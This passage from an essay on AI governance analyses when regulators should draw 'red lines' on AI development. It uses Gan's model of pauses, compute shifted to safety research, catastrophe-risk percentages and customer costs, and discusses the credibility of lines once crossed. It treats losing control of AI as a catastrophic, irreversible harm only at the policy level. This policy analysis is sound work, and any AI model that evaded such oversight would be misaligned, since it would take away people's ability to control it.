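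Gan then looks for a schedule that would work in practice. In this schedule, the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research in the first year. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can then repeat the original development path with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The laboratory keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have had from AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

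The timing results support an early line. At full speed, the risk passes the ceiling after 13 months, and three-quarters of the total danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. A regulator that learned of the crossing 81 days late would have lost more than half of the time left. A pause is most valuable at the start and loses value every month. After about month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research would increase the total risk, because the current model is already dangerous and the research has little future danger left to reduce.

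The percentages are only as reliable as the judgements behind them, but how the results depend on each other is informative. A regulator cannot honestly promise both low risk and a short delay without some evidence of how well safety research works, and nobody has measured that.

The ceiling would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors would have to estimate the monthly risk of catastrophe, and Koessler and colleagues warn that such limits reward companies for producing low estimates. The ceiling itself is also not very safe, since a total risk that stayed there for a year would add up to about a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan's schedule is much safer only because the risk stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

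The model also assumes that the laboratory obeys the rules, that computing power grows regardless of them, and that the danger ends once AI has overtaken the experts. The last assumption is doubtful because the AI would still be in use.

### The cost of drawing a line too early

An early line delays the benefits of AI, and Gan's results give a rough idea of how much is lost. The 13 per cent figure applies if safety research is only just productive enough. If it is as productive as Gan assumes, seven and a half months of learning are enough, and customers lose about 4 per cent.

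Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous full speed would be. If the risk were 5 per cent instead of 75, and every risk in the model shrank in proportion, the year-long version would lower it to about 0.3 per cent. Customers would then give up 13 per cent of five years' services to avoid 4.7 percentage points of risk. That is worthwhile if the harm from losing control of AI would exceed about three times the value of those services, which the harm from an irreversible loss almost certainly would. Someone who puts the risk at a tenth of a per cent could reasonably refuse a halt but still accept the much less burdensome tests that a yellow line requires.

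Some researchers worry that halting AI progress would also halt safety research, because they need advanced models to study advanced models' faults. Gan tested this with a one-year pause. In the basic scenario, pausing at once cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent, and starting later does no better. That remains true if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of what researchers learn early also stops being useful for later models. It is then best to pause after nine months, and the risk falls to 27 per cent instead of 30.

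Waiting therefore gains little even under assumptions that favour it. But the same assumptions make the whole plan less effective, because an early pause achieves much less if the safety methods learned from today's models don't work on much stronger ones.

The choice of what a line stops matters at least as much as its timing. In Gan's scenario, researchers learn about four times as fast during a pause when computing power moves from capability research to safety research as when it all goes to customers. A line should therefore stop developers from building stronger models but leave researchers free to study existing ones.

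Early lines could also lose credibility, because people may ignore the next line if a developer crosses one and nothing happens. But when a line includes a safety margin, crossing it should usually be harmless. Suppose the danger is equally likely to begin anywhere in the four doublings above the line. A model one doubling past the line then has a 75 per cent chance of being harmless. If it is harmless, the danger must begin somewhere in the remaining three doublings, and the chance that it begins in the next one rises from a quarter to a third. A harmless crossing is therefore a reason for more caution, unless it also shows that the original range was wrong.

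People are likely to draw the opposite conclusion, which can turn out badly. The world passed the 1°C boundary proposed in 1990 without any obvious sudden change, but by 2025 scientists had concluded that coral reefs were passing their tipping point, at about 1.2°C.

Governments can protect a line's credibility by saying beforehand what will happen if it is crossed. Inspections triggered by a false alarm would do little harm and teach the inspectors something, whereas a ban triggered by one could discredit the whole scheme. Governments should also decide in advance what evidence would justify moving a line. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research when it had nearly reached it, and even a sound reason for a change is hard to trust at that point.
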